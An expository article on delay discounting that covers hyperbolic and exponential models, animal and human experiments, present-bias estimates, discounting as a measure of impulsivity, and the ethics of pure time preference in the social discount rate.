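# Delay discounting, time preference and the value of the far future

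## Discounting by delay: the exponential and hyperbolic models

Suppose a person can have $50 today or $100 in thirty days. To someone who takes the $50, the delayed $100 is worth less than $50 when they choose. Psychologists call this fall in value delay discounting. They have measured it in pigeons, rats and people since the 1960s, largely because steep discounting looks like a laboratory version of impulsiveness. Economists came to the subject earlier, with a formula for how a consistent person would weigh the future. Economists and moral philosophers also debate the similar but separate question of whether a society should give less weight to wellbeing because it comes later.

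Delay discounting describes how the value a person or animal gives a reward falls as the delay to it grows, as inferred from their choices. Pure time preference (written ρ) is the yearly rate at which someone counts happiness or suffering for less merely because it comes later. The social discount rate (written r) is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker, such as a treasury costing a flood barrier, reduces the value of future consumption or money. It can be above zero even when ρ is zero, for instance because the treasury expects people to be richer by then. A fact about delay discounting does not by itself settle either of the other two. For example, one needs a moral premise to get from undergraduates' impatient choices to how much a person's pain should count in the year 2300.

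In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons held that future pleasures and pains ought to move us as strongly as present ones, once we allow for their uncertainty, but that no human mind works this way. The psychiatrist George Ainslie quotes the passage in *Specious Reward* (1975). Discounting wellbeing also differs from discounting money. The economists' standard model discounts "utils", units of satisfaction, which experimenters cannot hand out. White explains in *Measuring Time Preferences* that they gave people money as the next best thing. But people can save money, borrow it, or doubt that the experimenter will pay, so a choice between two sums may reflect these factors as well as any impatience.

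### Finding the indifference point

A single choice only puts a bound on how much someone values a delayed reward. If they prefer $50 now to $100 in thirty days, the delayed $100 might be worth $49 to them, or $5. Researchers therefore vary the offer until they find the indifference point, the immediate amount that the person values as much as the delayed reward.

Experiments with people usually find indifference points by adjusting the amount. The early adolescents in *Assessing the utility of a novel cortical marker of delay discounting (C-DD)* chose between a delayed $100 and an immediate sum that changed with each answer. In such procedures, choosing the immediate money lowers the next immediate offer, and choosing to wait raises it. The researchers tested seven delays (6 hours, a day, a week, a month, 3 months, a year and 5 years) and so obtained seven indifference points per person.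 They then fitted a curve to those points. A single number, the discounting parameter k, describes how steep the curve is.

Animals have to learn the offers from experience. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, a 2025 review, describes a typical arrangement in which one lever delivers a food pellet at once and the other delivers two pellets after 3 seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so that the animal learns what each delivers. Only the trials with both levers available measure its preference.

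Here it is often easier to adjust the delay. In *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats*, the larger reward was three pellets, at first with no delay. If a rat chose the larger reward on both free choices in a block of trials, the delay to it grew by 1 second in the next block. If the rat chose the smaller, sooner reward both times, the delay shrank by 1 second, and if it chose each reward once, the delay stayed the same. Each session began at the delay where the last one had ended. Over many sessions, the delay should settle around the value at which the rat has no preference between the two levers. The researcher therefore measures an indifference delay rather than an amount, and Mazur's test, below, depends on this measurement.

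### Two formulas and a change of mind

Write A for the amount of a reward, D for the delay and V for the value now. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion in each unit of delay:

V = A·exp(−kD)

Under hyperbolic discounting it falls fast at first and then ever more slowly:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The exponential formula entered economics with Paul Samuelson's 1937 model of discounted utility. In *Intertemporal discounting in psychology and economics*, Grüne-Yanoff writes that earlier economists treated discounting as an idealising assumption about rationality, and that behavioural economists later turned it into a claim about how people actually think.

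Exponential discounting is compound interest run backwards, and hyperbolic discounting is simple interest run backwards. For example, a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 per day values $100 in thirty days at 100/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = $40. At simple interest of 5% per day, $40 earns $2 a day and grows to $100 in thirty days.

The main difference between the exponential and hyperbolic models is the discount rate, the proportion of remaining value lost per unit of extra delay. This rate is −V′/V, where V′ is the slope of the value curve. For the exponential, V′ = −kV, so the rate is k at every delay. For the hyperbola, V′ = −kA/(1 + kD)², and dividing by V gives a rate of k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as D grows. At k = 0.05 per day, the hyperbolic rate is 5% a day at zero delay, 2% at thirty days, and about 0.9% at ninety.

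In the opening choice, a person with k = 0.05 prefers $50 now to $100 in thirty days, because the delayed $100 is worth only $40 to them now. If both rewards are moved sixty days later, the $50 is worth 50/4 = $12.50 and the $100 is worth 100/5.5 = $18.18, so the same person, with the same k, prefers to wait for the $100. The rewards are still thirty days apart, but a delay from today to day 30 reduces the larger reward's value by 60%, while a delay from day 60 to day 90 reduces it by only about 27%.

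| Chooser | $50 now | $100 in 30 days | $50 in 60 days | $100 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $12.50 | $18.18 |
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | $50.00 | $22.31 | $2.49 | $1.11 |
| Exponential, k = 0.01 | $50.00 | $74.08 | $27.44 | $40.66 |

Over time, this produces a preference reversal, a switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both draw near. The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the larger reward but switches to the $50 when it is ten days away, the point at which both rewards are worth $33.33. The chooser does this without having learned anything new.

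An exponential chooser with a single k never switches preference this way. Adding sixty days to both delays multiplies the value of both rewards by exp(−60k), so whichever was worth more still is. If k is below about 0.023 per day, the chooser waits however distant the rewards are, and if k is above that, the chooser always takes the $50. Steep discounting is therefore different from inconsistent discounting, though both can look like impulsiveness to an observer.

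Ainslie (2010) points out in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* that any curved discount function other than the exponential, not just the hyperbola, will make the values of some pairs of rewards cross as time passes, reversing the preference between them. Economists regard this as a defect, arguing that a competitor could repeatedly buy from someone who discounts this way when her valuation dips and sell back to her when it rises.

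### Pigeons and the matching law

Two lines of work led to the hyperbola. The economist Robert Strotz noted in 1956 that people often change their plans as time passes even though they have learned nothing new, and he drew a deeply bowed discount curve to account for this. He had no data for the curve. The data came from Richard Herrnstein's pigeon laboratory at Harvard, and at first had nothing to do with self-control.

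Ainslie (2015) describes the experiments. In 1961 Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys, each of which delivered grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. The birds divided their pecks between the keys in proportion to how often each delivered grain and, when the deliveries differed in size, in proportion to their size. This pattern is called the matching law. In 1967 Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein added a delay between the successful peck and the grain, and found that pecks were inversely proportional to the delay, so a key with a 4-second delay would get twice as many pecks as a key with an 8-second delay.

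If pecking tracks value, then value is proportional to 1/D, and a graph of 1/D is a hyperbola. That is a big assumption, because the birds were dividing their pecks between two sources of food for minutes at a time rather than choosing one reward over another. Ainslie turned to single choices, starting with a prediction that did not depend on the exact curve. If a bird prefers the larger, later meal when both are far off but the smaller one when it is close, it should be willing to give up the smaller option in advance. In his 1974 experiment, pigeons could peck a key whose only effect was to prevent them from later pecking for an immediate but inferior helping of grain, and some pecked it. An exponential discounter would have no use for such a key, because its preference between the two meals would not change as they got closer.

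In *Annotated Bibliography*, his own history of the work, Ainslie acknowledges that only a minority of the birds learned the trick, though those birds learned it robustly. He also says that the result only implied a temporary preference for the poorer reward; nobody had yet observed the preference reversing.

*Specious Reward*, Ainslie's 1975 paper, turned these results into a theory of impulsiveness. Its central idea is that people who discount hyperbolically relate to their future selves somewhat as they would to other people, and have reason to distrust those selves. One remedy is to restrain oneself by external means, such as taking Antabuse, a drug given to alcoholics. Another is to treat today's choice as a test case for all similar choices to come, which Ainslie thought more important.

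A calculation supports the second remedy. Suppose the choice between $50 and $100 recurs every sixty days, four times in all, with k still at 0.05. A person who considers only today's choice takes the $50. But the four sooner rewards together are worth $74.64 now and the four later ones $78.64, so a person who believes that today's choice will settle the rest does better to wait. An exponential chooser makes the same choice either way, because every pair has the same ratio of values as the first.

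Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) reported the reversal itself in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*. They let six hungry pigeons choose between a green key that brought 2 seconds of food after a delay of D seconds and a white key that brought 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whichever key the bird chose, so taking the earlier meal did not bring the next trial any sooner. D started at 0.01 seconds for every bird. For three of them it then rose in steps to 12 seconds; for the other three it jumped to 12 and came down in steps. The experiment took 320 sessions over eleven months.

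With D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the small meal. As D increased, all six switched to the large meal on most or all trials, at some point between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to 0.01, four birds went back to the small meal almost every time and two stayed with the large one. One of those two had been given the delays in increasing order and the other in decreasing order, so the order doesn't explain their choice. Perhaps they had formed a habit over months of waiting for the large meal.

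The six-out-of-six result is hard to reconcile with an exponential curve with one k per bird. It is weaker evidence for the hyperbola in particular, because any sufficiently bowed curve could produce the same result. The experiment compared choices made in different weeks at different distances, so it did not show a bird changing its mind within a trial. The 1974 experiment comes closer to showing this, because the early peck and the later temptation occurred in the same trial.

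### Mazur's test

In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur used the adjusting-delay method to tell the curves apart. A pigeon chooses between a small standard reward at a fixed delay, Ds, and a larger reward whose delay the experimenter adjusts up and down until the bird is indifferent. Da is the larger reward's delay at indifference, and R is the larger amount divided by the smaller. The experimenter repeats this for several values of Ds and plots Da against Ds, and the slope of the resulting line distinguishes the curves.

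At indifference the two values are equal. If discounting is exponential, setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

Da = Ds + ln(R)/k

which is a line of slope 1, whatever the amounts. An extra second on the small reward buys exactly one extra second on the large one. If discounting is hyperbolic, the equality becomes 1 + k·Da = R(1 + k·Ds), and so

Da = R·Ds + (R − 1)/k

a line whose slope is the ratio of the amounts. If the larger reward is three times the smaller, each second added to the small reward's delay must go with three seconds on the other side. The dollar example obeys the same equation: with R = 2 and k = 0.05 the line is Da = 2Ds + 20, and the two delays are thirty days apart exactly where Ds is ten days, the moment of the switch.

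Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) ran this test on a simulated learner in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. They also give the prediction for the reciprocal 1/D, which the matching law suggests. Its line also has slope R but passes through zero. The reciprocal would make a reward with no delay infinitely valuable, which the 1 in Mazur's 1 + kD prevents.

Mazur's pigeons produced lines with slopes greater than 1 that met the vertical axis above zero. The exponential model predicts a slope of 1 and the simple reciprocal model predicts an intercept of zero, so the results count against both. Two decades later, Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, repeated the test with three pairs of amounts (one food delivery against two, one against three, and two against three). The hyperbolic model predicts slopes of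 2, 3 and 1.5 for these pairs, while the exponential model predicts 1 for all three. In both species, the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts. Mazur and Biondi estimated from the intercepts that food loses value with delay four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

An exponential model could also give a line with a slope above 1 if the animal's k were smaller for larger meals. The slope would then equal the small meal's k divided by the large meal's k. To match the hyperbola exactly, k would have to fall in inverse proportion to the amount for every pair of meals, and it is hard to see why it should. Still, the slopes rule out only an exponential with one k for all amounts, and later experiments, many of them on people, have had to compare the curves more finely.

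### The β–δ model

Economists accepted the reversals more readily than the curve. Most of those who model them use a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 for a different problem, how much one generation cares about the ones after it. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, moved it inside a single person, with later selves in place of later generations, and called it quasi-hyperbolic. Time comes in periods, and the weights on them are

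1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is the share of value that remains after each period of delay, as in ordinary exponential discounting, and β is present bias, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of everything not available now. Laibson sets β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99 in one of his graphs. The first period of delay then reduces a reward's value by about 41%, and each later period reduces what remains by 1%.

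That is enough to make people change their minds. Seen from today, giving up a unit of satisfaction next period is worthwhile if it brings 1.01 units in the period after. When next period arrives, the same sacrifice has to bring 1.68 units. A person can therefore plan every year to start saving the next year. The consumer in Laibson's model foresees this and puts wealth in illiquid assets, which, like the goose that lays golden eggs, pay off over time but yield little at once. Laibson classed over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 as illiquid. This is consistent with his model but doesn't prove it, because people also buy houses to live in and, as Laibson acknowledges, may hold illiquid assets for their returns.

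The formula appeals to economists mostly because it is convenient, as Laibson acknowledges. It mimics the main feature of the hyperbola and keeps most of the exponential's mathematical tractability. From the second period on, it is an exponential. When β is 1, the formula becomes the standard exponential model, so a researcher can test that model by estimating one number.

The drawback is that all the extra impatience falls in a single step, between the present and the next period. With periods of one day and the same β and δ, consider the earlier choice between $50 and $100 thirty days later. On the day the $50 is available, it is worth more than the $100, which is discounted to $44.38. One day earlier the $100 is worth more, $43.94 against $29.70, and the same is true at every greater distance. A β–δ chooser therefore switches to the $50 only on the day it is available, whereas the hyperbolic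 chooser switched ten days ahead. Ainslie objects that the step accounts only for reversals that come from a surge of appetite or emotion, and imperfectly even for those. In *"Eyes open" self-control* he argues for returning to the original hyperbola, whose high tails give a person a reason to keep bargains with their later selves. He grants that no one can use his version to predict a unique preference from the incentives a person faces, which is a serious loss for an economist building a model of saving.

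## What experiments show about discounting curves and impulsivity

Ainslie and the economists who use the β–δ model disagree about the shape of the discount curve, but both assume that people give delayed rewards less weight, that the discount rate falls with delay, and that this is related to impulsiveness. These claims are separate, since a person could discount at a constant rate, or discount very steeply after careful thought. The evidence is strong that people discount, mixed on whether the curve is hyperbolic, and weakest on the link to impulsiveness.

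### Discounting in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put the same choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. They scaled the sums to local incomes, with the smaller one about a tenth of an average household's monthly income. In the United States, the first choice was $500 now or $550 in a year. People who took the $500 then saw the delayed sum rise to $600 and, if they still refused to wait, to $750. People who chose to wait saw it fall to $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the questions with payments in place of gains, and again with sums ten times as large. They turned all the answers into a score from 0 to 19, with higher scores meaning more discounting.

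Discounting appeared in every country. National average scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variance.

The researchers also looked for five anomalies, patterns of choice that a single constant discount rate cannot produce. Someone who chooses $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one, shows the anomaly they call present bias. 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more steeply than losses.

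This study solidly replicates discounting and its anomalies, but it does not establish the hyperbolic formula. Its questions covered only intervals of one and two years, which are too few to trace a curve. Other curves can also produce the present-bias pattern, as they can the pigeons' reversals. The hyperbola also doesn't explain the most common anomaly, because it uses the same k for gains and losses.

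Nobody in the study received the money they chose. That may matter little, because Gray and MacKillop (2015), in *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*, point to several studies in which people answered much the same way for real money. A bigger difficulty is that the answers may not reflect patience alone. Ruggeri and colleagues found extreme discounting of gains in countries with very high inflation, where a sum 10% larger may well buy less in a year's time, so it makes sense for even patient people to take the money now.

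### Predicting the reversal

If the hyperbola describes how a person discounts, that person's k should predict when their preference will reverse. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (Glautier et al., 2022) tested such predictions. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected the data.

The researchers first asked each participant 160 questions about hypothetical sums, at delays from a week to two years. Because people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, the researchers estimated two rates per person under each formula, one for £820 and one for £1,000. With two rates, the exponential model can also produce reversals if the smaller sum has the higher rate. A program then used each participant's rates to generate new questions for them. In the critical pairs, the model predicted that the person would choose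 the £1,000 when both sums were delayed, and the £820 when it was available immediately.

Very few of the 107 people in the analysis did this, under either model. The great majority took the £820 both times, so they were more impatient than their earlier answers implied. The extrapolation may explain this, since delays averaged about four months in the first set of questions and more than four years in the second. Glautier and colleagues suspect that reversals would have appeared at somewhat shorter delays.

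The results conflict on which curve did better. The hyperbolic model predicted the later choices better for 75 of the 107 people. But when the researchers fitted five models to all the choices together, an exponential with one rate per person beat each of the others by more than a million to one. When they compared the models separately for each person, the one-rate hyperbola was the best model for 42 people and the one-rate exponential for 36. These results can all be true because the overall comparison adds up how well each model fits each person, so a few people whom the hyperbola describes very badly can outweigh many whom it describes slightly better.

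The 107 also had unusually tidy data. Of the 282 people who finished the first stage, the researchers dropped 89 because their valuations did not fall steadily enough with delay, and another 84 because their exponential rate was not higher for the smaller sum. In *The problems with delay discounting*, Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021) object to the first of these filters, which is standard in the field and removes nearly a fifth of the data in a typical study. They argue that researchers therefore test the hyperbola only on data that suit it. They are partly right, but an exponential curve passes the same filter, so the filter gives the hyperbola no obvious advantage over it. The filter does hide how many people no smooth discount curve describes.

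### How large is present bias?

Economists have mostly asked how far β falls below 1. They often measure this with the convex time budget, in which a person divides a sum between an earlier and a later date and earns interest on whatever they put off. Researchers can vary the dates and the interest to estimate β and δ together, along with how quickly the value of extra money to the person declines as the amount grows.

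Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 such estimates from 28 articles. Using their preferred method of averaging dependent estimates, β was 0.976 for money, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 0.880 for effort, where people decide when to do tedious tasks. A simpler weighted average gave 0.994 for money and 0.907 for effort. All four averages are well above the 0.6 in Laibson's graph. With β at 0.976, moving $100 out of the present lowers its value by only $2.40.

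Money and effort plausibly differ because someone who receives $20 today can spend it next month, whereas a dull task is unpleasant when one does it. But the effort figure rests on only 24 estimates from nine studies, and some of the gap may come from what researchers chose to report. The less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, as one would expect if researchers had left some contrary results unreported. Two methods of correcting for this put β for effort between 0.90 and 0.93, while another put it at 0.993, or almost no present bias. The journal version (2021) uses the same 220 estimates and again finds modest selective reporting. The main source of variation is still the type of reward, though this effect weakens after correction.

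### A hyperbola without any delay

Even a clearly bowed discounting curve might not show how much people care about later rewards. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue that much of the bow comes from the difficulty of calculating what a delayed reward is worth. To test this, they removed the delay and kept the arithmetic. They describe the experiment in full in their 2024 manuscript.

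In the ordinary version, people compared a sum such as $50 in 12 months with a list of smaller sums available now. Their indifference point was where they switched between the delayed sum and the immediate ones. In the other version, which Enke and colleagues call an atemporal mirror, people valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4%. Any money they earned from these choices was payable immediately.

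The mirror problem has a right answer. Shrinking $50 by 4% twelve times leaves 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64. Shrinking it once leaves $48, and shrinking it 84 times leaves $1.62. These answers lie on an exponential curve because the experimenters designed the problem that way, and anyone who answers differently loses money. Nothing is delayed, so temptation and doubts about future payment play no part.

People consistently undervalued sums that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, reacting too little to the number of steps. Anyone who mistook these answers for discounting would see value fall fast at first and then ever more slowly. The researchers converted the answers into annual discount rates to compare the two versions. With delays, the rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirror version, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve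 steps, 86% as much.

Two curves can look alike for different reasons, so Enke and colleagues also tested whether the curves were linked. Among 500 people who did both tasks, those who put a low value on a shrunken sum tended to put a low value on the matching delayed sum, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In another experiment, the researchers asked people how sure they were of each valuation. As the delay grew from one month to seven years, the annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were unsure and by a factor of 2 when they were certain. The curve became even more bowed when the researchers wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and gave people 25 seconds to answer.

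The delayed payments in the main comparison were hypothetical, but the same link between uncertainty and a bowed curve appeared when people chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

So a good part of the hyperbola in choices about money may be calculation error, and people with perfectly exponential preferences could produce such a curve. The size of that part is less certain, because a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation in the answers unexplained, and even the confident participants' rates halved. Pigeons also produce bowed curves, but they learn about delays by waiting through them and have no percentages to compound, so this kind of numerical mistake can't explain their curves.

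When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to the mirror answers, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also a β of 0.85. Most economists would read that β as strong present bias, but the mirror involved no later date. A researcher who infers β from the shape of the curve can therefore find present bias where there is none.

Delaying both payments avoids the problem. A researcher can compare a choice between payment today and in six months with a choice between payment in six months and in twelve. The intervals are the same length, so a tendency to misjudge long intervals should affect both choices about equally. In this comparison, people's annual discount rates were about 4 percentage points lower when both payments lay in the future. In the mirror the corresponding change went the other way, so miscalculation cannot account for the effect. Present bias therefore still appears when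 measured this way, though it is much smaller than the curve alone would suggest. This is consistent with the values of β near 1 that Imai and colleagues found for money.

### Does a steep curve measure impulsivity?

Clinical researchers often care more about the steepness of the curve than its shape, and they treat steepness as a measure of impulsivity. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of addiction. A 2011 meta-analysis by MacKillop and colleagues found that people with addictive behaviours discount more steeply than controls. Bortolato and Madden (2022), who defend the measure, call such differences robust and medium-sized or larger in *Behavioral Addictions, Risk-Taking, and Impulsive Choice*.

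The association looks smaller when researchers measure how closely discounting tracks the severity of a problem across people. In their 2017 meta-analysis, Amlung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between discounting and the severity of addiction. Squaring that figure shows that the two measures share about 2% of their variation. Correlations for other behaviours are similar, and *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists them beside its own result for exercise.

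| Behaviour | Correlation with steeper discounting | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Addiction severity | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Food addiction | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Cannabis use | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| Physical activity | −0.16 | 2.4% |

The exercise figure comes from 12 estimates covering 1,782 people, nearly all of whom reported their own activity. The correlation has the sign one would expect, since exercise takes effort now and improves health later. But the results varied widely. Tan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a comparable population could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.07, a range that includes zero.

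Differences between groups can also sound larger than they are. Tan and colleagues cite a gap in discounting of 0.43 standard deviations between people with obesity or overweight and controls. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person from the heavier group discounts more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

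Bailey and colleagues accept that these associations are reliable but argue that they are too weak for steep discounting to be a core process in addiction or a marker of it. Steep discounting is also associated with depression, schizophrenia, bulimia and several other disorders, to a roughly similar degree, so a high k does not indicate which disorder a patient has. A short questionnaire about drinking is far better at detecting alcohol use disorder, correctly identifying 86% of people who have it and 89% of people who don't. A person's k is also a poor guide to their other decisions. In studies that measured discounting of five commodities, no single underlying tendency accounted for people's rates.

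A more basic objection is that the steepness of a discounting curve is the wrong measure of impulsivity. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues define impulsivity as a disposition to react without planning and without regard for the consequences, so a person can be impulsive in choosing either the sooner or the later reward. They imagine an employee who accepts the default pension plan without thinking, though it takes the largest share of pay. This choice is impulsive even though it favours the future. Self-control is also distinct from patience. A child who takes an apple now instead of two marshmallows in ten minutes chooses the smaller, sooner reward, but may need self-control to do so.

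They also describe Charlie, who agrees to buy a house in December and later decides, after weighing everything up, to pay $25,000 more to move in by October. She has switched to the sooner option without being hasty. This example is less convincing. Her $25,000 buys two months in the house and saves her from moving twice, so it is a poor measure of discounting. She also changes her mind after reconsidering the costs of waiting, whereas the reversals that interested Ainslie require no new thought or information. Van Baal and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that Ainslie himself located impulsiveness in those reversals. Clinical researchers later applied the term to k instead, which in the hyperbolic formula sets both the steepness and the bend of the curve.

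The data they cite support the same conclusion as their examples. In a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, 1,676 people completed ten behavioural tasks and ten questionnaires, all meant to measure impulsivity. Discounting correlated below 0.11 with the general factor behind the measures and with each of the more specific factors.

Defenders can reply that impulsivity is a cluster of distinct behaviours, probably with separate mechanisms in the brain. Bortolato and Madden treat it this way and count devaluing delayed consequences as one of those behaviours. If they are right, we shouldn't expect discounting to correlate strongly with other behaviours in the cluster, such as failing to stop a movement in time. There is also some evidence that steep discounting precedes problems with substance use. In *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders*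 (2020), steeper discounting at the outset almost certainly predicted more symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, although the effect was small. Haynes, Kvam and Olino still describe steep discounting as a form of impulsive decision-making in *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* (2026).

This dispute is partly about a word, and van Baal and colleagues allow that a reader may prefer to speak of "temporal" impulsivity. But if the components of impulsivity are barely correlated, as the defenders answer, then a high k is weak evidence that someone acts rashly, and calling it impulsivity encourages readers to assume that they do. Even allowing for unreliable measurement, the correlations are small. If half the variation in both discounting scores and addiction scores were noise, the true correlation would be 0.28 instead of 0.14, and the two would still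 share only 8% of their variation. The mirror experiment also suggests that k, when measured from choices about money, may partly reflect trouble with compound percentages.

### Whose rewards, and how far away

In nearly all these experiments, people choose between rewards they would receive themselves within days or a few years. Ruggeri and colleagues used delays of up to two years, and Enke and colleagues up to seven. Friedel, DeHart and colleagues (2014), in *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking*, offered smokers and non-smokers a hypothetical $100 at delays of up to 25 years. That is exceptionally long for this literature, but the $100 was still for the person choosing. Experiments on trading lives now against lives later study a different kind of choice.

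The fitted curves diverge enormously when extended over centuries. If someone values $100 in a year at $80 today, a hyperbola through that point gives $100 in 300 years a present value of $1.32, while an exponential through the same point gives it far less than a trillionth of a cent. Choices about one's own money can't show which curve is right over 300 years, because nobody would live to collect the payment.

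## Pure time preference and the social discount rate

When a treasury decides whether to build a flood barrier, most of the people who pay for it are not the people it will keep dry. Experiments on how people discount their own money are little help here. Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

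Here r is the social discount rate on consumption, ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer.

### Deriving the rule

A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing, now and later, can ask how much an extra dollar would add in different years. A person who consumes c has wellbeing u(c), so an extra dollar adds u′(c), the slope of u. The slope falls as c rises, because a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. η is the percentage by which the slope falls when consumption rises by 1%, or −c·u″(c)/u′(c) in symbols. Doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar does for them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

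If consumption grows at g a year, the value of an extra dollar falls at ηg a year, even when the planner cares equally about everyone.

The last step is to add pure time preference by multiplying wellbeing t years ahead by exp(−ρt). An extra dollar in that year then contributes exp(−ρt)·u′(c(t)). The first factor falls at rate ρ and the second at rate ηg, so the product falls at rate ρ + ηg, which is r. Greaves (2017) explains in *Discounting for Public Policy* that an investment then makes things better overall if its return exceeds r. This holds for projects too small to change the course of growth, and the usual version ignores inequality among people alive at the same time.

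So r can be well above zero even when ρ is zero. At 2% growth, people will consume twice as much in 35 years as they do now. With η at 1, giving someone $100 then does as much good as giving someone $50 today, even though the planner has not discounted anyone's wellbeing. If people grow poorer instead, g is negative, and with ρ at zero an extra dollar in the future is worth more than a dollar today.

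### The case for setting ρ at zero

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He had sounded less severe in an earlier after-dinner talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. He told his friends that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this at compound interest is "almost nothing".

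The philosopher Derek Parfit turned Ramsey's remark into an argument in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, and restated it with the economist Tyler Cowen in a 1992 chapter. They argue that nobody should discount wellbeing for time alone, because a date has no moral weight in itself. They accept that other things that go with delay do matter, such as uncertainty, greater wealth, opportunity cost and weaker personal ties, but say we should count each separately because these things do not grow at one fixed rate.

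Most people would agree, if they considered it directly, that a date has no moral weight. Curing a headache seems equally valuable in any year if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same. Parfit compares time with space. Our families tend to live near us, but nobody proposes that we care n percent less about people for each yard of distance. He also writes that at a constant discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 285 million, which does little to weaken his objection.

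Greaves reports a further argument from Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that she would be slightly better off in the next, and that the choice affects nobody else. It seems plainly better for her to live later, but a positive ρ can make that outcome count as worse. The example requires a person who could be born in either century, which would be difficult without a frozen embryo, but it isolates the date from other factors.

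A positive ρ also raises a problem about how to value the past. If the same rate extends backwards, so that earlier events always count for more, a death in 1800 was worse than the same death now. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasure at 60% a day but counts past and present pleasure equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because he values the two at only 0.8 of a Tuesday doughnut. By Wednesday he thinks he should have chosen the two. Greaves regards this as milder than a preference reversal, because Ben never tries to undo his own plan.

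Opportunity cost is one factor that accompanies delay. If investments return 5%, $100,000 of compensation payable in twenty years costs about $38,000 today, so it is cheaper to provide for a later injury than an earlier one. Parfit answers that the later injury is just as bad, and that the saving is real only if someone sets the money aside and pays the victim. He also points out that some benefits, such as a year's enjoyment of a stretch of countryside, cannot be reinvested.

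He treats uncertainty in the same way. If we expect someone to invent a remedy for radiation sickness, we should lower our estimate of future deaths from a leak, but the deaths that do occur matter just as much. Some predictions also become more likely to come true with time.

The Ramsey rule already accounts for greater future wealth separately, in the term ηg. Parfit objects that some of our successors may be poorer than we are, which an average growth rate hides. Beard and Kaczmarek reply, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, that rich people in the future are better placed to help the poor of their time, and that it may be unfair to ask people today to do it for them. That is a reasonable point about who should pay for a school or a pension, but it is weaker for damage that no later generation can repair, however rich it is.

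One could still defend a single rate as a convenience, because an official with hundreds of projects to appraise cannot estimate all of these factors for each one. Parfit concedes that a discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb. This defence supports using r as a budgeting tool, but it gives no reason to think that later wellbeing matters less.

### Partiality towards one's own generation

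Ordinary morality lets people do more for their families than for strangers. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a generation may favour itself in the same way. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree so widely that ρ should be zero partly because they have neglected reasons of this kind, which depend on who is acting.

Cowen and Parfit reply that Arrow's objection is aimed at the wrong claim. Someone can hold that future wellbeing is as valuable as present wellbeing without holding that we must always produce as much value as possible. A mother may rescue her own child first without believing that the child's life is worth more than a stranger's. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive ρ, but they too call it absurd to think present wellbeing simply better. They base their case on how people relate to those who live at other times.

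Beard and Kaczmarek report Mogensen's view that the next generation is collectively our children and later generations are ever more distant kin. If these relations justified halving our concern with each thirty-year generation, ρ would be about 2.3% a year, which is higher than most economists use.

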